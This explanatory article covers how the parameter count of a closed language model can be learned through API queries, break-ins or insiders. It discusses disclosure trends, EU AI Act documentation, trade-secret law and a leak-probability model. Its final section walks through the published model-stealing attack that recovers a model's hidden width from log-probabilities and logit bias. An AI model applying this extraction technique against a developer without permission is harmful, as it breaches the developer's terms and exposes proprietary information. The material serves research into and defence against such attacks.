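# How outsiders and insiders can learn the size of a closed AI model: API extraction, break-ins and employees

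## What a model's size is and why developers withhold it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It computes each prediction using a large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets by training the program on text. A model's "size" usually means its parameter count, the number of parameters it has. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models but do not publish this figure, although the engineers who build and run the models need it in their work. Outsiders have tried to infer it from the models' answers, speed and price. They could also learn it through a break-in or from someone who knows it.

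A model's weights are the values of its parameters. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model, which the parameter count alone does not allow. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers that it or a partner controls. Customers' software sends prompts to the model and receives answers through an API (application programming interface).

To produce that answer, the model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers. The length of the list is the model's width, or hidden dimension, and the number of layers is its depth. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by one more table of weights to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini,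 Paleka and colleagues, 2024) puts the vocabulary of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 100,000 tokens, so the model computes about 100,000 logits at every step.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, here −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. It equals the token's logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. Some APIs return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens along with the text. Some also accept a logit bias, an amount the customer adds to the logits of chosen tokens.

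### From width and depth to a parameter count

Most current language models are transformers, a design in which every layer has two blocks. The attention block lets the model draw on earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block processes each token by itself. A transformer is dense if every token passes through all of its parameters. For dense transformers, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a short formula:

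parameters ≈ 12 × depth × width²

The 12 comes from adding up the weights in one layer. The attention block has four tables of width² weights each. The feed-forward block usually stretches the list to four times its length and then shrinks it back, which takes two tables of 4 × width² weights each. Together, the two blocks have 12 × width² weights. For a width of 4,096 and a depth of 32, the formula gives 12 × 32 × 4,096², or about 6.4 billion weights.

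*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists the widths, depths and parameter counts of eight OpenAI models, which lets us check the formula. The model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has 6.7 billion parameters, and the formula gives 6.4 billion. Most of the gap comes from the embedding table, which the formula leaves out. This table holds one list of numbers per vocabulary token, and with the 50,257-token vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used, it adds 0.2 billion parameters. For the largest model, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, the formula gives 174 billion, and the published figure is 175 billion.

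Even for a dense model, width alone does not determine the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues trained a 6-layer model with a width of 4,288, and its prediction error was within 3 per cent of that of a 48-layer model with a width of 1,600. By the formula, the two have 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters. An outsider who knew only the width of 4,288 and assumed about 32 layers, as in the GPT-3 family, would have guessed 7 billion, about five times too many. The 6-layer shape was extreme and made for an experiment, but it shows how widely a developer can vary the number of layers for a given width.

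The mixture-of-experts design loosens the link much further. In such a model each layer holds several feed-forward blocks, the experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe a model from the French company Mistral with a width of 4,096, a depth of 32 and eight experts per layer, two of which process any one token. Apart from the experts its architecture is that of the dense Mistral 7B. Its total parameter count is 47 billion, and its active count, the number in use for any one token, is 13 billion. (The total falls short of eight times seven billion because the experts share the attention blocks.)

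The small test models in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) vary as widely in total size. At a width of 336 and a depth of 8, they range from 82 million parameters for the dense version to 765 million for the one with the most experts. They also show a limit of the formula, which ignores the embedding table and is therefore inaccurate for small models, where that table holds a large share of the parameters.

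| Model | Width | Depth | 12 × depth × width² | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, second-largest but one | 4,096 | 32 | 6.4 billion | 6.7 billion |
| GPT-3, largest | 12,288 | 96 | 174 billion | 175 billion |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4,096 | 32 | 6.4 billion | 47 billion |
| Test model, dense | 1,664 | 15 | 0.5 billion | 1.0 billion |
| Test model, 64 experts | 1,664 | 15 | 0.5 billion | 8.5 billion |

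Jiang and colleagues point out that a mixture-of-experts model's computation per token is proportional to its active parameter count, while the memory it occupies is proportional to its total parameter count. Speed and price are therefore evidence mainly of the active count. A quoted size for such a model is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which count is meant.

### How disclosure ended

Until 2022, developers reported a model's parameter count like any other scientific result, and often featured it prominently. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3's count of 175 billion in their paper's abstract and used public figures to trace the growth of earlier models from 100 million parameters to 17 billion. Developers also published counts for models they kept closed. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists Google's PaLM, from April 2022, as a closed-source model with 540 billion parameters,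 accessible only through an API.

OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023, when its *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave no details of the architecture, "including model size", or of the hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. In its charts, OpenAI plotted the computing power behind its smaller models as fractions of GPT-4's, which it set to 1 so readers could not recover the absolute figure. Google did the same that year with PaLM 2, stating in its report that details of size and architecture "are withheld from external publication" (quoted by Carlini and colleagues).

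The leading American developers still withhold their models' parameter counts. Palyekar noted in *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* (Reuters, August 2026) that OpenAI does not disclose the count for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic does not disclose the counts for Fable and Mythos. The *Financial Times* report she was summarising cited industry estimates of about 8 trillion parameters for Mythos 5 and 5 trillion for Fable 5, but these do not confirm the totals or cover the active parameter counts. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data filtering and reinforcement learning in three short paragraphs and gives no parameter count. Counts are public for models from several Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro (1.6 trillion).

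Withholding model size is part of a wider decline in what developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they reveal about their models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies, but they also found that some developers had stopped publishing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

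### The reasons for secrecy and the case against it

In 2023 OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding a model's size, "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models", but explained neither. The competitive reason is easier to understand. A rival who knows the size of a successful model learns what scale was enough for its performance, without paying for the experiments. Size also helps outsiders estimate costs. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a dense model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, and about six per parameter for each token of training. A rival or a large customer who knew the active parameter count could therefore roughly estimate the computing cost and compare it with the listed prices.

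Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, suspects that developers hide parameter counts partly to keep outsiders from checking what a model costs to run. *Data Scientists Cite Lack of GPT-4 Details*, a Virtualization & Cloud Review trade article from the month of GPT-4's release, cites an anonymous data scientist who thought OpenAI was turning from research to revenue and did not want competitors to overtake it. Both are guesses, though they fit the first reason OpenAI gave.

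The safety argument is weaker for the parameter count alone. Carlini and colleagues take the argument to be that attackers do better the more they know about a model. That is plausible for everything OpenAI withheld taken together, including the training method and details of the architecture. It is much less clear how an attacker would use just the parameter count, and OpenAI gives no example in its report.

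Researchers who want developers to disclose model sizes argue that outsiders need them to compare models. If a closed model beats an open one on a test, Nikolić writes, nobody outside can tell whether the developer found a better algorithm, used better data or built a larger model. If two models score the same, the smaller is preferable because it costs less to run, but users have to know which one it is. Rough figures would be enough for him, because he is interested in gaps of 40 per cent or more, and the difference between 30 and 32 billion parameters hardly matters in practice. A parameter count does not measure quality, and one count is not enough for a mixture-of-experts model, but these are reasons to publish both the total and active counts rather than neither.

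In the absence of published figures, estimates vary enormously. David Ramel, who wrote the trade article, repeated a claim from 2021 by Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. More careful estimates come with wide margins. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* draws on a database in which the research institute Epoch AI grades its entries: the true value should lie, with 90 per cent confidence, within a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" entry, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. (The grade describes the shakiest of three figures, for computing power, parameters and training data, so a given parameter count may be better than its label.)

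### How little there is to steal

A model's parameter count is a secret that contains very little information. An exact count near 1.8 trillion takes 41 bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions, because it lies between 2⁴⁰ and 2⁴¹. Most people who want the figure would settle for a less precise one. The count can double a little over 13 times between 1 billion and 10 trillion, so an outsider who wants only the right factor of two has 14 possibilities to tell apart, which takes 4 bits. An estimate that Epoch AI would class as "speculative" spans about 10 of these doublings, so by itself it rules out very little.

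The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits each, take up a terabyte, roughly 200 billion times as much information as the exact parameter count. Transferring them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about 22 hours. A company that monitors its network for large outgoing transfers has a fair chance of noticing such a theft, but the monitoring can't detect an employee telling someone the parameter count from memory.

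Keeping the parameter count secret also requires guarding more than the number itself. Jiang and colleagues describe Mixtral's entire shape in a table of ten whole numbers, including its width, depth and number of experts. Anyone who sees such a table for a closed model and knows the general design can calculate the total with simple arithmetic.

### Querying, breaking in and asking people

An outsider can learn a closed model's size by querying the model, breaking into a system that stores the number, or getting it from someone who knows it.

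Querying covers two techniques that people often confuse. API extraction uses the text that the API returns, and the log-probabilities where the developer supplies them. A side-channel attack uses other signals that the system gives off while it works, such as its response time, power use or memory traffic. Carlini and colleagues separated the two in their work by assuming an attacker who sees prompts and answers but can infer nothing from timing. They contrasted this with an earlier attack by Wei and colleagues, who recovered the sizes of a model's hidden layers using a program running on the same server.

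API extraction and side-channel attacks can start from the same request. A customer who sends a prompt can study the log-probabilities that come back, which is API extraction, or time the response, which uses a side channel. A developer who stops returning log-probabilities makes the extraction harder but does not hinder the timing. Some side channels require access that ordinary customers lack, such as access to the machine running the model.

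Carlini and colleagues computed part of the model from answers that the API gave to any paying customer, without entering a server or copying a file. OpenAI had approved this for those of its models whose weights they extracted. The word "stealing" in the paper's title adds to the confusion. In a break-in, an intruder gets into the developer's or a partner's systems without permission and reads the parameter count from a document, a configuration file or the weights themselves. Someone who knows the number can also pass it on, with or without permission, which needs no technical attack. The chance of that depends partly on how many people know it.

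## Who is allowed to know, by company rule, contract and law

"The people who know" a closed model's parameter count can mean those allowed to know it, those who could look it up, or those who remember it. These groups overlap, but none contains the others.

Suppose a developer runs a closed model with 1.8 trillion parameters. The engineers who trained it are allowed to know its size, can open the files and know the number. An official at a regulator may have a legal right to ask for the number but never have asked. A storage administrator isn't allowed to know it, but she can see that the weights fill 3.6 terabytes. If she also knows that each parameter takes two bytes, she can calculate the number. An engineer who resigned last year can no longer open the files but still remembers it. A friend he told at a rival company also knows it, despite never having had permission or access.

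Company rules, contracts and laws determine who has permission to know a model's size, and those people are the authorised group. An insider is anyone in that group, or anyone whose work gives them access to records of the size. A storage administrator who can open those records is an insider, and a former engineer who remembers the size is an outsider. Rules, contracts and laws also affect who has access, because a company can lock its files, but people who have already learned the size still know it after they lose access.

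### Engineers and other staff

The engineers who plan a model's training choose its width, depth and number of experts, so they know its size before the model exists. The engineers who run the finished model for customers need the same figures to fit its weights into the memory of a group of chips and to predict how fast it will answer. Whoever buys the chips needs at least a rough idea of how much memory the model needs and how fast it will run.

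Most other employees can do their work without the number, and OpenAI has reportedly begun to restrict what they can find out. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, describes a practice called "information tenting", in which employees can access only the projects they are cleared for. While OpenAI was developing o1 under the codename "Strawberry", the people working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who had access to the project. OpenAI also introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. These details are second-hand, since the *Financial Times* relied on several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

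The same reports link the changes to OpenAI's suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on the answers of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. Tents would not prevent distillation, since it needs only the answers. They do reduce the number of employees who could describe an unreleased model to an outsider. They probably do less to hide the size of a released model, because the teams that run it, speed it up and plan its capacity all have to work with it.

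*How useful is the information you get from working inside*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, offers some evidence of how well such compartments work. They think a technical employee of a leading AI company closes more than half of the knowledge gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the company's chief executive. This is a personal guess about all kinds of private information, and it implies that ordinary engineers lack access to a good deal of it.

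Buck and Anders estimate that OpenAI kept o1 secret for 10 months, and say it wrongly assumed that other companies already knew the training method behind it. But people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. The laws describe how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training data. A company that knows them and can estimate a rival's computing power can reasonably guess the size of the rival's model. Buck and Anders do not say whether the two companies learned the laws from a leak or from their own experiments.

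The post also gives evidence that information reaches people who don't have permission to know it. Buck, who drafted the post, writes that researchers at AI companies occasionally tell him, unprompted, things that seem to be leaks of important proprietary information, and that he often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. None of his examples is a parameter count, though that would be easier to pass on in conversation than most of what he describes.

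### Cloud hosts and investors

A developer that rents its computers stores its weights on another company's machines. That company may also be an investor with contractual rights to the technology. OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft is the best-documented case.

OpenAI (2025) summarised the agreement it signed with Microsoft in October of that year, when Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI's new for-profit corporation. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. Its rights to "research IP", the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, were to end in 2030 or when an expert panel verified that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first.

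In OpenAI's summary, research IP "does not include model architecture, model weights, inference code, finetuning code", or intellectual property in data centre hardware and software, and the same sentence says that Microsoft retains its rights to these. The exclusion therefore exempts them from the earlier expiry date for research IP, without taking them away from Microsoft. The Decoder read the clause the same way.

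OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may now serve its products through any cloud provider.

Microsoft very probably has permission to know the parameter counts of OpenAI's models. The published summaries leave open which of its employees may see them, and whether OpenAI gives Microsoft a description of each new model or only the right to use it. Microsoft could therefore hold rights to an architecture that only a few dozen of its engineers have seen.

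The number of partners is growing. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Neither an investment nor a computing contract by itself entitles Amazon to see a model's architecture. But engineers have to adapt a large model to each new type of chip, and if the chip's manufacturer helps, its staff will need the dimensions of the tables they are fitting into memory. Even if the manufacturer doesn't help, the company hosting the model can measure how many machines it occupies.

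### Outside evaluators

Developers also let outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities and other faults. In most of these tests, evaluators give the model prompts or tasks and examine what it does, which doesn't require knowing the model's size. Evaluators would need more information or access to check how much computing power went into training or to study the model's internal workings.

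Anthropic has asked for both evaluation and secrecy for several years. In a submission to a US government agency, Anthropic (2023) proposed that outside auditors should be able to protect valuable intellectual property, because its theft could threaten national security. It also proposed that developers register a model's specifications with their home government before training starts, in a registry with the strongest available protection. Those specifications would presumably include the model's planned size.

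Anthropic's more recent proposals are less specific about what evaluators should see. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require developers of the most capable models to use external evaluators. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for evaluators to have "sufficient access to frontier models", which can mean an account for sending prompts or access to the weights. The policy also calls for developers to protect themselves against threats from inside the company as well as outside.

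In September 2026 the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedding third-party evaluators and that OpenAI had pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator who works inside a company might come across the architecture as any employee might. But the commitment to embed evaluators doesn't settle whether they may see the parameter count. That would depend on each evaluator's contract and, at a company that keeps information in restricted "tents", on which tents the evaluator may enter.

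### Regulators and business customers in the European Union

Under the European Union's AI Act, a public authority can demand a model's parameter count. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, explain that Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give different information to different audiences. On request, developers must give technical documentation to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must give narrower information to "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. They must also publish a summary of the training content, which does not include the parameter count.

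The European Commission's *Annex XII* includes "the architecture and number of parameters" in its list of information for downstream providers. If every company that builds a product on a closed model received the exact figure, the group allowed to know it would be very large.

In practice, developers can give these companies much less. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a voluntary code for meeting the Act's requirements, signatories document each model in a standard way. They can use the accompanying *Model Documentation Form*, which specifies who gets which figures and at what precision.

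| | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameter count | At least two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computation used for training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| Computation used to run a benchmark task | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | Nothing |
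| When the developer must provide it | On request | On request, through the AI Office | Without being asked |

The highest of the eight ranges is "more than 1 trillion" parameters, which covers Kimi K3 and, if the industry estimate is right, Mythos 5. A downstream provider that received the form for a leading closed model would learn only that the model has more than 1 trillion parameters, which the provider could have guessed.

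The form has no box for the active parameter count, but the AI Office could estimate it from the other entries. The sample entries are 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations and 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. If both described the same model, and training took six operations per active parameter for each token, the model would have 2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.5 × 10¹³), or about 270 billion, active parameters.

National authorities can make a similar estimate, although the form gives them only a range for the total number of parameters. They also receive a description of a benchmark task and the computation it takes, to two significant figures. Another pair of sample entries gives 5.1 × 10¹⁷ operations for generating 100,000 tokens. At two operations per active parameter for each token, that would imply about 2.6 trillion active parameters. This rule is approximate and leaves out some of the work a model does on long texts,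 but an authority would still learn far more about the active count from this estimate than from the range.

Officials don't necessarily know the size of any particular model, because the AI Office has to request the information. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for what is strictly necessary for its task at the time. The Code also requires developers to keep the documentation, including earlier versions, for 10 years after they put the model on the market, so the lawyers and compliance staff who maintain it can look up the figure too.

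The difference between the annex and the form could still cause disputes. Margoni and King point out that under Article 53(7), sharing information with downstream providers must not compromise trade secrets, which gives developers a reason to offer a range. But by the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a downstream provider could argue that a range with no upper limit is not a "number of parameters".

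When officials do receive the figure, Article 78 obliges them to keep it confidential. Margoni and King read that article as allowing disclosure where EU law requires it or a public interest justifies it. They rely partly on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company could not defeat a person's request for information under data protection law simply by declaring the information a trade secret, and that an authority or court had to weigh the interests in each case. Margoni and King think the same approach should apply under the AI Act. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies may claim secrecy for basic features of their systems and so obstruct the Act's transparency duties.

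These arguments help a member of the public very little in learning a model's size, because the Act gives the public no right to that figure. They matter more to downstream providers, which do have that right.

### What trade-secret law protects

Someone outside the authorised group can learn a model's size without breaking the law, depending on how they learn it. The relevant rules come mainly from trade secret law. Maienza observes in *Trade secrets in the AI era* that AI developers increasingly rely on trade secrets alongside or instead of patents. A patent would require the developer to publish the invention, whereas a trade secret lasts as long as the developer can keep it.

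Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of the same year, sets equivalent conditions. Margoni and King think these criteria suit well-defined know-how better than a large collection of training text from public sources. By that reasoning, a parameter count is a good candidate for protection because it is precise and useful to a rival.

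Trade secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so limiting which employees know a model's size has a legal purpose as well as a practical one. A developer that let visitors read its models' dimensions off a whiteboard would have trouble persuading a court that they were secret. Clearances, confidentiality agreements and access logs are evidence that it took care. The steps need not be perfect, so one careless employee does not automatically end the protection, but general publication does, no matter who is to blame.

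American law forbids people to acquire a trade secret by "improper means", which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage, breaking a duty of secrecy and inducing someone else to break one. An outsider who pays an engineer to reveal a model's size is therefore liable along with the engineer. So is a rival who uses the figure while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from such a breach. Prosecutors have also brought criminal cases against employees. Under an exception for whistleblowers, an employee may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

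The American statute expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from improper means. A person who buys a machine and takes it apart to work out how it was built does not break this law. The EU directive similarly allows people to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is publicly available, or one they lawfully possess if no valid legal duty limits what they may learn from it.

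An outsider can legally estimate a model's size from its published prices. But if the developer's terms of service forbid reverse engineering, a paying customer who sends the API thousands of prompts designed to reveal the architecture has broken a contract. The developer can close the account and perhaps sue for damages. It is unsettled whether the customer has also misappropriated a trade secret, which would expose them to much heavier penalties.

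In the United States, the customer could reply that the promise in the terms not to reverse engineer is different from a duty to keep a secret, and that they never received the secret in confidence. The developer could answer that the statute lists reverse engineering alongside "any other lawful means", so the exclusion covers only lawful methods, and that breaching a contract is not lawful. The customer's reading seems closer to the purpose of the exclusion, since otherwise any seller could remove it by adding a clause to its terms. But a court might take a different view of someone who opened many accounts or lied about their identity, because misrepresentation is on the list of improper means.

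Under the European text, a duty in the terms of service may count as a valid legal duty to limit what the customer learns. Read literally, though, the text makes such a duty relevant only for products in someone's lawful possession, not for products available to the public. It is debatable whether a hosted model is available to the public, because anyone can open an account, but the model stays on the developer's servers and users receive only its answers. The researchers who computed the width of OpenAI's models from API answers did not test these questions, because they had the company's approval to extract the weights.

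### How long a group can keep a number

The more people are allowed to know a model's size, the more people could reveal it. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives a way to estimate the chance of a leak using only the size of the group, the time that has passed and the chance that any one member leaks the secret in a year. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come to light.

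Call that yearly chance *p* and the number of people *N*. The chance that one person stays silent for a year is 1 − *p*. If people act independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, and the chance of at least one leak in the year is

φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Grimes treats φ as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks occur at random moments. The chance that the secret is out after *t* years is then

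L = 1 − e^(−*t*φ)

The original paper mistakenly used this formula for groups that shrink over time as well, even though φ changes from year to year in such groups. Some of the resulting curves rose and then fell, but the probability that a secret has already leaked cannot fall over time. About five weeks later, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced *t*φ with the sum of φ over the whole period (an integral). The two versions give the same result for a group of constant size. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later application of the model, uses the corrected version.

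Grimes estimated realistic values of *p* from three scandals that insiders had exposed, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached one half by the time each came out. For the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, he used all 30,000 employees of the US National Security Agency and a duration of 6 years, which gives a *p* of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gives nearly the same value with 6,700 people and 25 years. A scandal over unsound forensic evidence at the FBI, with 500 people and 6 years, gives 245 in a million, about 60 times as high.

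If 1,000 people must keep a model's parameter count secret for three years, Grimes's lowest rate gives a φ of 0.0041 and about a 1.2 per cent chance of a leak. If each person instead had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, φ would be 0.63 and the chance of a leak about 85 per cent.

| Yearly chance of a leak per person | 100 people, 3 years | 1,000 people, 3 years |
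|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest) | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.0245% (his highest) | 7% | 48% |
| 0.1% (illustration) | 25% | 85% |

The formula is slightly off at the higher rates because Grimes uses φ, a probability that cannot exceed 1, as an average number of leaks, which can be greater than 1. If each of 1,000 people independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking each year, the chance that somebody leaks within three years is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. At the lowest rate, this calculation and Grimes's formula agree.

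This error is small compared with the uncertainty about *p*. In *Reader Comments* on the journal's website, mjrobbins and RichardSJTol (2016) attacked the equations, and one comment called the input values "completely unsupportable". Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, sets out the problems in detail. There are only three cases, and they differ greatly. All three secrets came out, and nobody can count the secrets that did not, so the sample may make leaks look more common than they are.

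Hagen's most damaging objection is that Grimes counted whole institutions, although most of their employees cannot have known about the secret. Grimes did so deliberately, to get a low estimate of *p*, and acknowledged that the number of people who knew was probably much smaller. If 300 people at the National Security Agency had known about the programme instead of 30,000, *p* would be 100 times higher, and the chance of a leak among our 1,000 people would rise from 1.2 to about 63 per cent.

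It is unclear whom to count instead. Hagen cites the philosopher M. R. X. Dentith, who noted that none of the three men who exposed these scandals had taken part in the wrongdoing. They worked in or for the institutions and found out about it. This suggests counting everyone who could look up the secret. For an AI model, that includes people like the storage administrator. The count should also include former employees, so it tends to grow over time even if the company's staff does not.

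A parameter count also differs from the secrets in Grimes's sample, which were serious abuses revealed by people who believed the public ought to know. Few engineers will feel that way about a model's width, so deliberate disclosure should be rarer, but they may be less careful in conversation. Grimes's model uses a constant yearly risk of exposure, whereas a parameter count becomes less sensitive once the company has replaced the AI model.

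Finally, Hagen shows that a single leak was not enough to expose the secret even in Grimes's own examples, although Grimes assumes that it is. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, described the National Security Agency's access to the company's network, and two of the agency's employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward before Snowden. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. By the same logic, if an engineer told several people a model's true size, the public would be unable to distinguish the figure from false rumours, but a rival with good reason to trust the engineer would learn the size.

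## Recovering a model's exact width from token probabilities

Until March 2024, customers could measure the exact width of some closed models from the API's answers. Two research groups worked out how at about the same time, and both published that month. Their methods use a fact of linear algebra about a language model's last step, which turns a list of numbers into logits.

### Why the logits contain the width

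Call the width *h*, and call the list of *h* numbers that comes out of the last layer the hidden vector. The table of weights that turns this list into logits, W, has one row of *h* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in the hidden vector and adds up the results. For all tokens at once, this is

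logits = W × hidden vector

The hidden vector changes from prompt to prompt, but W stays the same. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 therefore produces 100,000 logits from 4,096 numbers, so the logits cannot all vary independently.

A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens illustrates the consequence. The table gives its W and its logits for three prompts.

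| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, hidden vector (2, 1) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (1, 3) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| E | (−1, 2) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The logit of token E for prompt 2, for example, is −1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 5.

Suppose an outsider can see the logits but not W or the hidden vectors. She has all the logits for the first two prompts, but only those of A and B for the third, which are 3 and −1. She can get both by doubling the logits for prompt 1 and subtracting those for prompt 2. The same calculation correctly gives 2 for C, 4 for D and −5 for E. She learns nothing new from the third prompt, and won't from a fourth or a hundredth, because every list of logits this model can produce is a mixture of the first two.

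The five logits are the coordinates of a point in five-dimensional space. The points for all possible prompts lie on a two-dimensional plane because the width is 2. If the width were 3, the third prompt's logits would almost certainly have broken the pattern, and the fourth prompt's logits would have been the first she could predict. An outsider can find the width of a real model by collecting lists of logits from different prompts until new lists are only mixtures of the old ones, then counting the independent lists.

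On a real computer, no list is an exact mixture of others, because the model rounds its numbers. The outsider therefore uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the independent directions in which the lists vary and gives each a singular value, which measures how much they vary in that direction. For the three prompts of the toy model, the singular values are 8.9, 6.7 and 0. Rounding errors would turn the 0 into a very small number, but the drop after the second value would still be obvious. Carlini and colleagues find the largest ratio between one singular value and the next, and count the values before that drop.

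They illustrated this with Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. Each new prompt added another large singular value until they had used 2,048 prompts. After that, the number of large values stopped growing.

### Checks on models of known width

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models. They recovered the exact widths of Pythia-6.9B and two of Meta's LLaMA models, the larger of which has a width of 8,192. Their results were one too low for two others, at 1,599 instead of 1,600 for GPT-2 XL and 2,047 instead of 2,048 for Pythia-1.4B. In a blog post, they attributed the missing dimension in Pythia-1.4B to normalisation, a step that rescales the hidden vector just before the last multiplication.

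The sixth model, GPT-2 Small, has a width of 768, but the method gave 757. To find out why, the researchers collected the model's hidden vectors for 10,000 queries. At the model's usual numerical precision, these vectors varied in only 757 directions. At a higher precision they varied in all 768, but the variation in the last dozen or so was far weaker than in the rest. The method therefore measures how many dimensions the model noticeably uses, which can be slightly fewer than it has. A dense model's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width, so an error of 11 in 768 changes the size estimate by only about 3 per cent.

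Carlini and colleagues recovered the same width for LLaMA 7B, with the same number of queries, when its weights were stored at 16, 8 and 4 bits each. They tested the lower precisions because developers often use them to save memory, and the extra rounding could have blurred the drop.

### Getting the logits from an API that hides them

These tests used complete lists of logits, which no commercial API the researchers knew of provided. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens at a time. Combining these two features was enough to reconstruct the rest of the logits.

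Take prompt 1 in the toy model, and suppose its API returns only the two most likely tokens. Those are C and A, so the customer learns nothing about E. She sends the prompt again with a bias of 10 on E, which raises its logit from 0 to 10. The API now returns E with a log-probability of −0.0015 and C with −7.0015. Both numbers are logits, including any bias, minus the same unknown constant, which disappears when she subtracts one from the other and leaves 7. She then takes away the bias of 10 and learns that E's logit is 3 lower than C's. In general, for a token *i* and a reference token R that she leaves alone,

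logit of *i* − logit of R = (log-probability of *i* − log-probability of R) − bias

By repeating this for the other tokens, she gets the whole list of logits relative to the reference token. She can find the width without knowing the missing constant, because subtracting each list's average from its entries removes the constant and almost always leaves the number of dimensions unchanged.

When an API returns five log-probabilities per answer, a customer uses one for the reference token and learns a new logit from each of the other four. In theory, a customer can skip the reference token and learn five logits per answer, but Carlini and colleagues found that this magnified rounding errors so much that they needed more queries and still got less precise logits.

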